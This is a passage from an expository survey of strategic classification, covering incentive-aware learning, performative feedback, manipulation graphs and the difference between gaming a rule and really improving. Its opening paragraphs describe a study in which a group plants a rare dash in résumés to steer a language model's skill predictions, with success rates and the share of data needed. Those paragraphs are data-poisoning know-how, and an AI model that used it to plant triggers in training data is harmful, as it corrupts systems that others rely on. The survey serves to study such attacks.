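The model can mislabel a case with the signal only if ordinary examples of that case are at least as common in the training data as the group's examples. The group supplies a fraction α of the training data, and ordinary examples with the signal make up (1 − α)ξ, where ξ is the share of ordinary data that contains the signal. The model can therefore mislabel at most (1 − α)ξ/α of the group's cases. If one ordinary résumé in 1,000 contains the symbol, a group with 1% of the data succeeds at least 90% of the time. If one in 10,000 does, 0.1% of the data is enough for the same success rate.

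Hardt and colleagues tested this on nearly 30,000 freelancers' résumés, using a language model that assigned up to ten IT skills to each. As a signal, a group of participants inserted a rarely used small dash every 20 words. When the group could change both text and labels, it reliably controlled the model's output with less than 0.5% of the data, or fewer than 125 résumés. When it could change only the text, members who already had the target skill added the dash. About 10% of the people with that skill, or 1% to 5% of the whole dataset depending on the skill, had to take part for the model to include it among its predictions. Even then, the group couldn't reliably make it the model's top prediction.

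Training the model for longer made it easier for the group to control, since a better-fitted model learns the planted pattern more thoroughly. The experiment covers more than 2,000 training runs, but the platform never checks for suspicious symbols. A platform that removed unusual characters would defeat this signal, and the group would have to find another.

Controlling a prediction is useful only if the prediction affects what people receive. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner show that if promotion by the platform raises a member's revenue by b, the group's average gain is at least b times the group's success, S(α). Members also have to want to join. In a simple model by Hardt and colleagues, joining has a cost c, and outsiders receive a fraction g of the benefit without joining. People gain from joining only if S(α) > c/(1 − g). With c = 0.2 and g = 0.5, the group sustains itself once its success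 passes 40%. With g = 0.9, the threshold is 200%, so nobody has a reason to join. A group that relies on a secret symbol is therefore hard to sustain if outsiders can copy the symbol, even if a tiny group could make it work.

Several groups with different goals may also try to influence the same model. In *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026) derive limits on each group's success that the group can calculate even if it knows only part of the others' sizes and plans. The researchers altered synthetic and US census data as such groups would, and the limits held for classifiers trained on the altered data.

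### When feedback steadies the system

Weak feedback helps a system recover from a brief manipulation. Suppose someone buys 8 hours of fake viewing in one round of the video example. With e = 0.5, this raises the next predictions by 8, 4, 2 and 1 hours, so the effect fades. With e = 1.2, the increases are 8, 9.6, 11.5 and 13.8 hours. If the manipulation persists, its effect doesn't fade even when the loop converges. Adding 1 fake hour every round raises the stable prediction by 1/(1 − e), which is 2 hours with e = 0.5 but 10 hours with e = 0.9.

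The feedback can be strong in practice. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite an online experiment in which consistently moving the top search result down changed its traffic by as much as 66%. One precaution is to release new models less often. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) warns that releasing them too eagerly can shift the data in ways that hinder convergence. Collecting more data between releases works better when people react strongly, though it takes more data overall.

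Keeping old data can also help. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves, with no assumption about how people react, that a learner can reach stability by retraining and then choosing at random among its past models. In the example where outcomes flip at ½, a learner that averages all past outcomes predicts 0, 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4 and so on, approaching ½. No single model does noticeably better on the resulting mixture of 0s and 1s. But stability can be a weak guarantee. If the runaway video prediction is capped at 100 hours, it becomes stable there, although people watch for 130 hours.

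*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) controls strong feedback by penalising large predictions. If the platform adds δ × prediction² to the squared error, its next prediction is (10 + e × prediction)/(1 + δ), which converges when the size of e is below 1 + δ. With e = 1.2 and δ = 0.5, the prediction settles at 33.3 hours, far below the actual time of 50 hours. The ranking is still right, because a video that starts from 20 hours instead of 10 gets a prediction of 66.7. If only the ranking matters, the platform can instead rescale all its predictions to a fixed overall size after each round. Hardt proves that this recovers the underlying ranking however strong the positive feedback is, as long as the feedback affects all items equally.

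The same analysis applies to language models trained partly on text from earlier models. If 10% of each round's training data is fresh human text and the rest comes from the latest model, the gap between the model and the human text shrinks by 10% a round, or about 90% after 22 rounds. If developers keep all the old data and add new data in the same proportions, the gap after t rounds shrinks in proportion to t^−0.1, so reducing it tenfold takes ten billion times as many rounds. These results assume unlimited data and a perfect fit, so they don't account for the sampling errors that can make a model lose rare content.

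When some people react more strongly than others, self-interest can push a worse item above a better one in the ranking. Suppose one video starts from 10 hours, and its maker buys fake views in proportion to how much the platform promotes it, which raises its e to 1.2. A better video starts from 20 hours, but its maker buys no views and its e is 0.5. With a penalty of δ = 0.5, the predictions settle at 33.3 for the first video and 20 for the second, so the platform keeps promoting the worse one.

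## When ruling out manipulation reduces the data needed

Designers often have to choose a rule from past cases, before they can retrain it on people's reactions. The more rules they consider, the more cases they need, because a larger set is more likely to include a rule that fits the sample only by chance. Zhang and Conitzer (2021), in *Incentive-Aware PAC Learning*, showed that requiring incentive compatibility can exclude so many rules that far fewer cases are enough. The requirement then acts as regularisation, a restriction that prevents overfitting. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", the standard goal of finding a nearly optimal rule with high probability.

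### How flexible a set of rules is

The usual measure of flexibility is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of cases for which the set of rules can produce every possible pattern of acceptances and rejections.

Suppose a bank considers only rules that accept everyone whose savings reach some cutoff. It can accept or reject any single customer by moving the cutoff. But if one customer has $200 and another has $500, no cutoff accepts the first and rejects the second, so the VC dimension is 1. If the bank considers rules that accept savings within some range, it can produce all four patterns of acceptance and rejection for two customers. With three, it can't accept the outer two and reject the middle one, so the VC dimension is 2. If the bank considers every possible rule, it can fit any pattern for any number of customers. The VC dimension is then infinite, and a rule's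 perfect fit to past customers doesn't indicate how well it will work on new ones.

With a VC dimension of d, the designer needs about

(d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

past cases, multiplied by a constant. With probability at least 1 − δ, the rule with the fewest errors on the sample will then have an error rate within ε of the best rule in the set. Halving ε takes four times as many cases.

### Who can pass as whom

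Zhang and Conitzer describe manipulation by a reporting relation, which lists who can pass as whom. The relation also covers costs, since one person can pass as another if doing so costs less than acceptance is worth. They assume that everyone wants to be accepted and that the past cases show people's true features.

In a version of the paper's three-point example, applicants' certificates have three possible levels, and anyone can fake a certificate one level above their own. Half of the applicants are at level 1 and unqualified, and the other half are at level 2 and qualified. Ordinary empirical risk minimisation finds a rule that accepts level 2 and rejects level 1, which makes no errors on past cases. Once the rule is in use, everyone at level 1 shows a level 2 certificate and is accepted. Half of the decisions are then wrong, and more data wouldn't help.

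A rule that accepts only level 3 would make no errors, because people at level 2 can fake a level 3 certificate and people at level 1 can't. But on past cases the rule seems to reject every qualified applicant, so the ordinary method never chooses it.

Like Levanon and Rosenfeld's method, the incentive-aware version of empirical risk minimisation counts errors after people have responded to the rule. In effect, a rule accepts everyone who can pass as someone it accepts, so "accept only level 3" becomes "accept levels 2 and 3". Zhang and Conitzer prove that the number of cases this method needs depends on the VC dimension of these effective rules, and that no other method can do much better.

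The effective rules can be much simpler than the original ones. Suppose the bank's customers can hide savings by moving money to another account, but can't claim more than they have. If the bank accepts only people with exactly $300, everyone with $300 or more gets in. Every rule becomes a cutoff like this, so if the bank considers every conceivable rule, the VC dimension falls from infinity to 1.

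The effective rules can also be more complex than the original ones. Suppose each rule accepts exactly one of eight documents. No rule accepts two documents, so the VC dimension is 1. But if each document is available to a different subset of the same three people, the designer can admit any subset of them by choosing which document to accept. The effective VC dimension is then at least 3, and it can be arbitrarily large with more documents.

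### Rules that nobody wants to game

A classifier is incentive-compatible if, whenever it accepts someone, it also accepts everyone who can pass as that person. Nobody then gains by changing their features, so the designer can use ordinary empirical risk minimisation over the incentive-compatible classifiers.

Suppose A can pass as B and B can pass as C. An incentive-compatible rule that accepts C must accept B, so it must also accept A, even if A can't pass as C directly. In general, if a chain of such reports leads from one person to another, no incentive-compatible rule can reject the first and accept the second. Incentive-compatible rules therefore can't produce every pattern of acceptances and rejections in a group that contains two such people.

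Now take a group in which nobody can reach anyone else. The designer can pick any part of it and accept those people, along with everyone who can reach one of them. This rule is incentive-compatible and rejects the rest of the group, so every pattern of acceptance and rejection within the group is possible. The size of the largest such group, which Zhang and Conitzer call the intrinsic VC dimension, therefore equals the VC dimension of the set of all incentive-compatible rules.

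The intrinsic VC dimension depends only on who can pass as whom. The incentive-compatible rules in any set the designer starts with can't be more flexible than the full set of incentive-compatible rules, so the designer can use the intrinsic VC dimension as d in the formula above. When customers can only under-report their savings, the intrinsic VC dimension is 1, because the richer of any two customers can pass as the poorer. The bank then needs only about log(1/δ)/ε² cases, even if it starts with no idea what a good rule looks like. Without the reporting relation, a bank that started with no such idea could learn nothing useful.

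The benefit shrinks as the number of features grows. Suppose the bank sorts both savings and income into 100 bands, and customers can under-report either. There are 10,000 combinations, so the VC dimension of all possible rules is 10,000. The largest group in which nobody can pass as anyone else has one member for each savings band, with income falling as savings rise. That makes 100 members, still far fewer than 10,000. But if the bank uses exact amounts instead of bands, such a group can be any size, and the bound becomes infinite.

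### What incentive compatibility costs

A low intrinsic VC dimension lets the designer find nearly the best incentive-compatible rule from few cases, but that rule may be inaccurate. Suppose a charity wants to help the 30% of people with the lowest savings. Richer people can pass as poorer ones, so an incentive-compatible rule that accepts any of the intended recipients must also accept everyone richer. The most accurate such rule rejects everybody, which is wrong 30% of the time.

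In the extreme case where everyone can pass as anyone, the intrinsic VC dimension is again 1, but the only incentive-compatible rules accept everybody or nobody. *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents* (2025) uses this case to prove that no algorithm can learn a nontrivial set of rules under every possible reporting relation. Making manipulation easier can lower the intrinsic VC dimension but never raise it, so the best available rule can be nearly useless in the problems that need the least data.

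The charity can't do better by giving up incentive compatibility, because its reporting relation is transitive. If A can pass as B and B can pass as C, then A can pass as C. Suppose B gets accepted under some rule by passing as C. Then if A can pass as B, A can also get accepted by passing as C. The effective version of any rule is therefore incentive-compatible, so the revelation principle holds here. The sample bound then applies to incentive-aware learning too, even when the rule isn't required to be incentive-compatible.

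Zhang and Conitzer prove that this holds only for transitive relations. In the certificate example, people at level 1 can pass as level 2 and people at level 2 as level 3, but people at level 1 can't pass as level 3. An incentive-compatible rule that accepts level 2 must also accept level 1, so it gets at least half the decisions wrong. The rule that accepts only level 3 gets none wrong, but it relies on qualified people faking a certificate.

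Limits on how far people can move usually have this effect. In the earlier admissions example, a cutoff of 80 made no mistakes, but only because qualified people with scores below 80 bought points. The most accurate incentive-compatible rule rejects everyone, so it is wrong about the 40% who are qualified.

Lechner and Urner (2022), in *Learning Losses for Strategic Classification*, object to strict incentive compatibility for this reason. In their example, features are whole numbers and everyone can move one step up or down. Any rule that treats two neighbouring numbers differently gives someone a reason to move, so the only incentive-compatible rules accept everybody or nobody.

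Lechner and Urner propose a compromise that counts a loss whenever a rule misjudges someone based on their true features, or rejects them as they are but would accept them after a change. In the admissions example, every cutoff from 60 to 80 has a loss of 20%, since each gives a fifth of applicants a reason to buy points. They prove that a designer can learn under this loss from a finite sample whenever the original rules have a finite VC dimension. They also show that a slightly wrong reporting relation does only limited harm, so the compromise is robust to some errors in the designer's model of people. However, it may give up accuracy that an ordinary error count would allow.

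### Applicants who leave things out

*Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues, 2020) tested incentive-compatible classifiers on applicants who can hide information but can't invent it. American colleges, for instance, often accept either the SAT or the ACT as an admission test. An applicant with a low SAT score and a high ACT score can hide the SAT score and look like someone who took only the ACT. If every applicant had taken both tests, the college could reject anyone who reported only one. Hiding information is transitive, so requiring incentive compatibility doesn't reduce the accuracy a designer can reach in principle.

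The researchers used credit records from four countries, balanced so that guessing would be 50% accurate. They deleted a fifth of the values at random to represent innocent omissions, then simulated applicants who hide whatever hurts their chances. They ran ordinary logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, after filling each gap with the feature's average or most common value. The incentive-compatible version coded every feature as zero or more, treated a missing value as zero, and allowed no negative weights, so hiding something could never raise a score. A third method, MinCut, searched all possible incentive-compatible rules for the one with the fewest errors on the sample.

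The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over 100 runs, with numerical features sorted into bands:

| | Australia | Germany | Poland | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression, honest applicants | 80.9 | 65.9 | 78.3 | 69.7 |
| Ordinary regression, applicants hide data | 72.3 | 55.4 | 50.3 | 50.1 |
| Incentive-compatible regression | 80.5 | 65.3 | 77.3 | 66.7 |
| MinCut, all features | 53.4 | 50.3 | 49.9 | 55.0 |
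| MinCut, four features | 78.9 | 62.9 | 69.2 | 64.9 |

When applicants hid data, the ordinary regression lost between 9 and 28 points of accuracy. The incentive-compatible regression was at most 3 points less accurate, and never more accurate, than the ordinary one had been with honest applicants. The experiments don't measure whether it needed fewer cases.

MinCut's results show that incentive compatibility can be too weak a restriction by itself. Applicants can't turn one complete application into another by hiding values. With many features, the intrinsic VC dimension is therefore very large, and most new applicants resemble nobody in the sample. MinCut did much better with four features, which allow fewer combinations.

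An ordinary model can also resist manipulation by luck. With four features that weren't sorted into bands, ordinary regression on the Australian and Polish data came within 0.1 points of the best incentive-compatible method, even when applicants hid data. The values it filled in for missing data happened to count against applicants, so they had little reason to hide anything.

Krishnaswamy and colleagues warn that their methods may hurt people whose data are missing for innocent reasons, such as immigrants without a credit history. Some of this harm is unavoidable, because if an applicant could be accepted without providing any information, anyone could be accepted by hiding everything.

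### When manipulation makes learning harder

Without incentive compatibility, manipulation can make a simple learning problem impossible. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (Filmus, Moran and colleagues, 2026) proves this for people who can each move a fixed distance along a line. In a simplified version of the construction, each rule stands for a subset of the numbers from 1 to n. The rule accepts one point slightly above each number in its subset, always at the same distance, which is unique to that rule. No two rules accept the same point, so the VC dimension is 1.

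If people can move by a third of a unit, the codes stop mattering. A person a third of a unit above 5 can get accepted under exactly the rules whose subset includes 5. The designer can therefore produce every pattern of acceptances and rejections for n such people, and the full construction makes the effective VC dimension infinite.

Few designers would use such rules. Filmus and colleagues prove that learning remains possible if fixed formulas using arithmetic, comparisons, exponentials and logarithms can describe both the rules and the available moves. This covers linear classifiers, decision trees and common neural networks. The general theorem doesn't give the required sample size.

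Limiting people's options for manipulation also reduces the data needed. In *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification*, Cohen, Mansour and colleagues (2024) prove that if each person can pass as at most k others, a designer who knows the reporting relation, which they call the manipulation graph, needs at most about log k times as many cases as with honest applicants.

Differences in what people want can also make learning harder. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* gives the example of early Covid-19 testing, which some people wanted and others avoided because they feared losing income. Its strategic VC dimension is the largest number of people, each with their own features and strength of preference, for whom the rules can produce every pattern of outcomes after everyone responds. This number can be arbitrarily large even when it would be 1 if all preferences were equally strong.

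For linear classifiers with d features, however, the strategic VC dimension is at most d + 1, the same as without manipulation, provided that a given change costs everyone the same. If costs can depend on a person's starting features, the dimension can be infinite with only two features, even if everyone wants acceptance equally. Under the separable costs of Hardt and colleagues, the dimension is at most 2 for any set of rules, as long as nobody is indifferent, so here too manipulation can simplify the problem. But *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) proves that a finite strategic VC dimension doesn't guarantee learning when people really improve.

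Designers may also not know who can pass as whom. A lender might see a customer's credit score without knowing whether the customer would find it easier to open a new card or change jobs. Cohen and colleagues give the learner a list of candidate graphs, one of which is correct. Their algorithm picks a candidate that allows as few moves as possible while still fitting the observed moves, together with a classifier that makes no errors under it. It looks for the fewest moves because a graph that allows too many can also fit the data, so picking any candidate that fits can fail. The extra data the algorithm needs grow with k times the logarithm of the number of candidates. To observe people's options, the learner announces a rule that accepts everything except the current person's true features. A lender that did this would have to approve everyone who had any way to change their application.

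The problem is harder still if each person has a different, unknown set of options. Shao, Blum and Montasser (2023) prove in *Strategic Classification under Unknown Personalized Manipulation* that the number of cases needed can then grow in proportion to the number of rules under consideration, instead of its logarithm. With 1,000 rules, that means a factor of 1,000 instead of about 10.

The number of mistakes is again at most logarithmic in the number of rules if each person can move anywhere within some unknown distance and the learner sees their true features before choosing a rule. The learner can then rank the rules by how far the person would have to move to satisfy each one, and use the middle rule. If it wrongly accepts the person, every rule at least as easy to satisfy is also wrong, and if it wrongly rejects them, every rule at least as hard to satisfy is also wrong, so each mistake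 eliminates about half of the remaining rules.

### Training data that people have already changed

Zhang and Conitzer's theorems assume that nobody has manipulated the training data. This is reasonable if a bank uses data from customers who had no stake in the study, but less so if it uses data from past applicants who were trying to satisfy an earlier rule. *The Strategic Perceptron* (2020) points out that even if a straight line separates the true features of qualified and unqualified people, there may be no line that separates the features they show.

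A designer who knows the manipulation graph can get unmanipulated data by accepting everyone for a while, since nobody then has a reason to change their features. Cohen and colleagues show that the designer needs no more cases than if the true features had been visible from the start. For a lender, however, those cases include loans to people who won't repay.

If the designer has to make good decisions while learning, accepting everyone leads to too many mistakes. Cohen and colleagues study the worst-case number of mistakes when people arrive one at a time and some rule in the set would make none, and compare two points at which the learner might see features. If the learner sees each person's true features before choosing a rule, the number grows with log k. If it sees features only after people have responded, the number can grow in proportion to k for any learner that doesn't randomise.

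## When adaptation makes predictions more accurate

In most of the problems so far, people changed their features without changing the fact the designer cared about. If they change that fact too, their reactions can make a prediction come true. Suppose a course admits students who do well in an exam. A student can raise their score by studying the subject, which is an improvement, or by practising tricks for guessing multiple-choice answers, which is a manipulation. A student who only wants to get in will choose whichever adds more points per hour.

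### Choosing what to reward

Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan analysed this choice in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018). In their model, an agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several activities, and each activity raises one or more features. The designer sees the features but not the effort, and decides how the features add up to a score.

Suppose the course can also count homework. An hour of study adds 3 points to the exam mark and 3 to the homework mark. An hour of practising tricks adds 5 points to the exam mark only, and an hour of copying adds 5 to the homework mark only. If only the exam counts, the student practises tricks, because they earn 5 points an hour and studying earns 3. If the course adds the two marks together, the student studies, because studying earns 6 points an hour and each shortcut still earns 5.

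If each shortcut adds 7 points an hour, no rule that rewards higher marks can get the student to study. The student can match an hour of study with 3/7 of an hour of tricks and 3/7 of an hour of copying, about 51 minutes in total, and use the other 9 minutes to raise the marks further. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, in general, a designer can get agents to put their effort into an activity unless some mix of other activities produces at least as much of every feature with less effort. They also proved that whenever a rule that rewards higher features works, some weighted sum of the features works too.

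Some valuable work isn't measured by any feature. In 1991, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modeled a worker who divides attention between a task the employer can measure and one it can't. A bonus for the measured task draws attention away from the other. For example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores may neglect pupils' curiosity. Holmström and Milgrom proved that the best bonus can be zero if the worker would put in some effort for a fixed wage and the job is worthless without the unmeasured task.

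Field experiments that rewarded teachers for their pupils' test scores have found both good and bad effects. In Kenya, Paul Glewwe, Nauman Ilias and Michael Kremer found that rewards raised scores on the exams that counted towards them, but not on other exams. Teachers held more exam-preparation sessions, but their attendance didn't improve and they didn't set more homework. In India, Karthik Muralidharan and Venkatesh Sundararaman found that a similar reward also improved answers to conceptual questions and scores in subjects that earned no bonus.

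### Why good incentives need causal knowledge

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, the designer knows what each activity achieves, but designers who have only past data often don't. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a university that can predict students' success from their school grades and the make of car their parents drive to the visit day. If the two are correlated in past data, the data may not show which one affects success. If the university gives applicants credit for the car, families will rent better cars.

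John Miller, Smitha Milli and Moritz Hardt proved in 2020 that designing incentives for improvement is at least as hard as causal inference, or working out what causes what. In outline, suppose a procedure could find a rule that leads people to improve, if one exists. To learn whether a feature causes an outcome, a researcher could use the procedure to search for a rule that improves the outcome by rewarding that feature. If the search found one, the feature would be a cause. Researchers could therefore use the procedure to answer causal questions, so it can't be easier to build than a method for answering them.

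### Reactions as experiments

Bechavod and colleagues show that people's reactions can supply the missing causal knowledge. In their model, the true outcome is a weighted sum of the features plus noise, and features that don't affect the outcome have a weight of zero. The learner announces its estimated weights. Each person then puts a limited amount of effort into changing the one feature that raises their score most per unit of effort. The learner sees the changed features and the resulting outcome, and after each batch of people it refits its weights to all the data by least squares.

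Suppose grades and car quality, measured on suitable scales, were always equal in past data, and success rises by 1 for each unit of grades. Weights of 1 for grades and 0 for cars fit the data perfectly, but so do weights of 0.3 and 0.7. If the university announces the second pair and families rent cars that are 2 units better, the university's predictions rise by 1.4 while success stays the same. Grades and car quality are no longer equal, so when the university refits its model, it gives cars a weight of 0, and families stop renting them.

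The proof compares how much a wrong weight worsens the fit with how much noise can hide. Once people have changed a feature, a wrong weight for it worsens the fit by an amount that grows with the batch size n. After T people, noise can hide an effect of order √T. The error in the weights of changed features is therefore at most of order √T/n, or 1/√T if the learner uses a few large batches.

This guarantee covers only the features that people have changed, and a learner can get stuck before they have tried them all. Suppose two features raise the outcome by 1 and 2 per unit, everyone starts at zero on both, and the first announced rule favours the weaker one. Everyone changes the weaker feature, so the data fit any weight on the stronger one. A common way to break such ties is to choose the smallest weights, which sets the stronger feature's weight to zero. People then keep working on the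 weaker feature, and the learner never corrects the error. To prevent this, Bechavod and colleagues add a large weight in directions in which the data have not varied. People then try every feature within as many batches as there are features, but some may spend a batch changing a feature that doesn't affect the outcome, such as how often they rent cars.

The method also requires agents to really change their features, rather than misreport them. If students fake their grades, their reported grades rise but their success doesn't, and the learner may wrongly conclude that grades don't matter. If everyone changes two features in the same fixed proportion, the learner can't separate their effects, however much data it has.

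### A strict rule that people can grow into

Even a designer who knows which features matter can't observe everything that affects the outcome. In *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026) consider a lender who sees applicants' income and education. Income affects whether they repay. Education doesn't, but it predicts repayment because family background, which the lender can't see, influences both education and repayment.

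In a worked example from the paper, a causal feature x, such as income, is spread evenly from −1 to 1. Half of the applicants have a helpful background (u = 1) and half don't (u = 0), and a person repays if x + 0.5u is at least 0. Everyone with an income of 0 or more repays, and nobody below −0.5 does. Between −0.5 and 0, repayment depends on background, which the lender can't see.

If applicants couldn't change their income, a cutoff at 0 would reject some who would have repaid. Now suppose everyone is willing to raise their income by up to 0.5 to get a loan. Applicants between −0.5 and 0 raise it to 0, where they will repay whatever their background. Applicants below −0.5 stay where they are, and the lender correctly rejects them. The lender accepts 75% of applicants and makes no mistakes.

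The rule still works if people become willing to make larger changes. With a budget of 0.7, applicants who start at −0.7 or above reach the cutoff, and all of them can then repay. In the earlier admissions example, gaining points didn't make applicants more qualified, so if they could have raised their scores by 30 points instead of 20, some unqualified applicants would have reached the cutoff of 80.

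Góis and colleagues prove this for any number of causal features under four main conditions:

- The causal features and the hidden factor fully determine the outcome.
- Moving a causal feature in the right direction never makes the outcome worse.
- The hidden factor matters only within a region that people can cross with limited effort.
- Everyone's budget is at least the largest distance from a point in that region to its upper edge.

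A rule that ignores non-causal features and accepts everyone at or above the region's upper edge then has zero error, and it remains optimal for every larger budget.

Here, a stricter rule can help applicants too, whereas it only adds to the burden on qualified people when features can't change outcomes. The linear rule that makes the fewest mistakes before anyone reacts uses both features. Once people respond to it with budgets of 0.5, it accepts 87% of applicants, and 16% of all applicants get loans they don't repay. If a loan is worth 0.5 to an applicant, applicants as a group prefer the strict rule as long as the harm from getting a loan they don't repay, such as losing their home, is more than about 0.43.

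Apart from the proofs, the evidence comes from simulations. As budgets grew, the most accurate linear rule put less and less weight on the non-causal feature, and eventually none. Rules that still used that feature did badly when people had larger budgets than the designer had assumed. Góis and colleagues found the same pattern with real incomes and ages from a credit dataset, but they used formulas to generate the hidden factor, the repayments and people's reactions.

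### When effort is scarce

If budgets in the loan example are only 0.4, the cutoff at 0 wrongly rejects the 2.5% of applicants who have a helpful background and an income between −0.5 and −0.4. This cutoff is still the best linear rule as long as budgets are at least 1/3. Below 1/3, the best linear rule changes suddenly and uses the non-causal feature as well.

Designers can also respond to limited effort by setting nearer targets, but this can reduce total improvement. In *Setting Fair Incentives to Maximize Improvement*, Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues (2022) study people who aim for the nearest target above their current skill and give up if none is within reach. Suppose two people have skills of 0 and 3, and each can gain up to 5 points. With one target at 5, they gain 5 and 2 points, or 7 in total. If the designer adds a target at 4, both stop there and gain only 4 and 1 points, or 5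 in total.

Ahmadi and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for placing targets to maximise total improvement. If there are only a few groups, starting at different levels, and everyone can improve by the same amount, some set of targets gives every group a fixed fraction of the improvement it could have had from targets designed for it alone. This can be impossible if people differ in how much they can improve. The model does not include cheating.

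### When hidden causes matter everywhere

If background or luck can decide the outcome at any income, no cutoff is completely safe. Góis and colleagues then compare rules by their logarithmic loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. A rule trained only on causal features, with data from before anyone reacts, has a limited loss because the relationship between income and repayment stays the same when incomes change. But it doesn't use the information about background that education provides.

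A rule trained on all the features uses that information, but its loss has no upper limit. Suppose a bank requires a forecast repayment probability of 99%, and applicants raise their forecasts to exactly 99% by changing a feature that is easy to change but doesn't affect repayment. If only 60% of them repay, the average loss is about 1.85, compared with 0.67 for an accurate forecast of 60%. The loss grows without limit as the bank moves its requirement closer to 100%.

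In the simulations, the rule that used only causal features did much better when the non-causal feature was easy to change. When the causal feature was much easier to change than the non-causal one, the rule that used all the features did slightly better, because education was still informative about background. The guarantee for causal features also assumes that the hidden factor is unrelated to them. Family background probably affects income too, so people who have just raised their income may repay less often than people whose income was always that high.

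### When tricks are cheaper

Góis and colleagues assume that any change in a causal feature is real, but applicants can sometimes fake a causal feature such as income. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) cites evidence that candidates for schools and jobs present themselves as more analytical when an algorithm assesses them, but this doesn't show whether they become more analytical.

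Alhanouti and Naghizadeh model a score that people can raise by cheating or by improving. Improving costs more but tends to add more points, and the exact gain from either is uncertain. Suppose acceptance is worth 1. Cheating costs 0.1 and adds 0 to 10 points, while studying costs 0.3 and adds 10 to 20, with all gains in each range equally likely. Someone 1 point below the cutoff has a 0.9 chance of acceptance if they cheat, for an expected payoff of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Studying guarantees acceptance but yields only 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, so they cheat. For someone 6 points below, cheating yields 0.3 and studying still yields 0.7, so they study. People less than 2 points below the cutoff cheat, those between 2 and 17 points below study, and those further below do nothing.

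If the firm raises the cutoff by 5 points, the people who would have cheated are now 5 to 7 points short, so they study instead. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh prove, under several assumptions about how scores and gains are distributed, that a firm that anticipates reactions chooses a higher cutoff than one that doesn't. Fewer unqualified people then get in by cheating, and if improving is easy enough, more people get in that way. But more of the qualified people cheat, because some who would have passed the old cutoff now fall just short. If improving is too hard, everyone who reacts does so by cheating, wherever the cutoff is.

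By the same reasoning, fairness rules can weaken a disadvantaged group's incentive to improve. Under the paper's assumptions, this can happen when a firm lowers the group's cutoff to equalise acceptance rates.

### Promotion and relegation

Repeated tests can make improvement worthwhile even when cheating raises a score just as much and costs less, because skill carries over to later tests while the effect of cheating does not (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026, *Multi-Level Strategic Classification*). Suppose a unit of skill costs c, a fraction γ of it remains in the next round, and people value a saving in the next round at β times the same saving today. The remaining skill saves them γc in the next round, which is worth βγc today, so the effective cost of learning is (1 − βγ)c, or 0.36c if β and γ are both 0.8. If cheating costs less than this effective cost, no series of tests can get people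 to improve.

Above this limit, Huang and colleagues design a ladder of levels with rising rewards. People move up by passing a test and move down if they fall below their level's standard. Higher levels also help people learn, as when a good student gets more attention from the teacher. In the model, each level above the first adds another δ to a person's skill every round.

The designer sets the standard for level l at δ(l − 1)/(1 − γ), where this help exactly replaces what people forget. With γ = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, the standards are 1 point apart. Someone at level 3 with a skill of 2 keeps 1.6 and gains 0.4, so they stay at 2 without further effort. If the standards were closer together, people would cheat their way up and gain the skill once they reached the higher level, and if they were further apart, people's skills would keep slipping back. Huang and colleagues prove that if rewards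 are high enough and cheating is not too easy, this ladder can bring people to any level of skill through honest effort alone. Without the help from higher levels, any ladder can sustain only a limited amount of skill.

The ladder can fail badly if the designer is too optimistic about people. In a simulation that started from the distribution of real credit scores, a designer with correct information chose six levels and nobody cheated. The table shows what happened when the designer misjudged one thing at a time. The designer's utility combines accuracy, people's skill and the cost of rewards.

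| Designer's mistake | Loss of designer's utility | Cheating at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Overestimates how much skill people retain by 10% | 82.4% | 100% |
| Overestimates how much people value the future by 10% | 32.8% | 28% |
| Underestimates the cost of improving by 30% | 15.2% | 99% |
| Overestimates the cost of cheating by 30% | 12.0% | 0% |

Mistakes in the opposite direction cause a loss of at most 0.4%. A designer who is unsure should therefore assume that people forget quickly, care little about the future and find it hard to improve.

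### Users who want the right answer

Loan applicants want approval whether or not they can repay, but users of a recommendation system usually want it to predict their preferences accurately, which is also the system's goal. In *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives*, Levanon and Rosenfeld (2022) call a learning task incentive-aligned if some classifier is at least as accurate after people respond to it as the best classifier would be if nobody responded.

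In their simplest model, each user has a private opinion about the correct answer, and this opinion is wrong with probability ε. Users change their features to get the prediction they believe is correct, if the change is cheap enough. The system should encourage such changes exactly when it learns a classifier for which

P(user can't change the prediction, and it is wrong) + ε × P(user can change the prediction) ≤ the lowest error possible without reactions.

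The left-hand side is the error after people react. Users who can change their prediction always end up with the one they believe in, so their final predictions are wrong with probability ε. The others have to accept the classifier's prediction. Suppose the best classifier without reactions is wrong 15% of the time. Under another classifier, 70% of users can change their prediction, and the classifier is wrong about 5% of the remaining 30%. If users' own opinions are wrong 10% of the time (ε = 0.1), the total error is 1.5% + 7% = 8.5%, which is lower than the error of either the original classifier or the users alone. If ε = 0.2, the total error rises to 15.5%, which is higher than the 15% error without reactions.

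Many standard methods for training classifiers look for a boundary with a wide gap between it and the nearest cases. But users who change their features stop exactly on the boundary, so the gap is zero for many classifiers, both good and bad. Levanon and Rosenfeld instead measure the distance from users' original features to a boundary shifted by the furthest the users would move. This method requires users' private opinions during training, but not afterwards.

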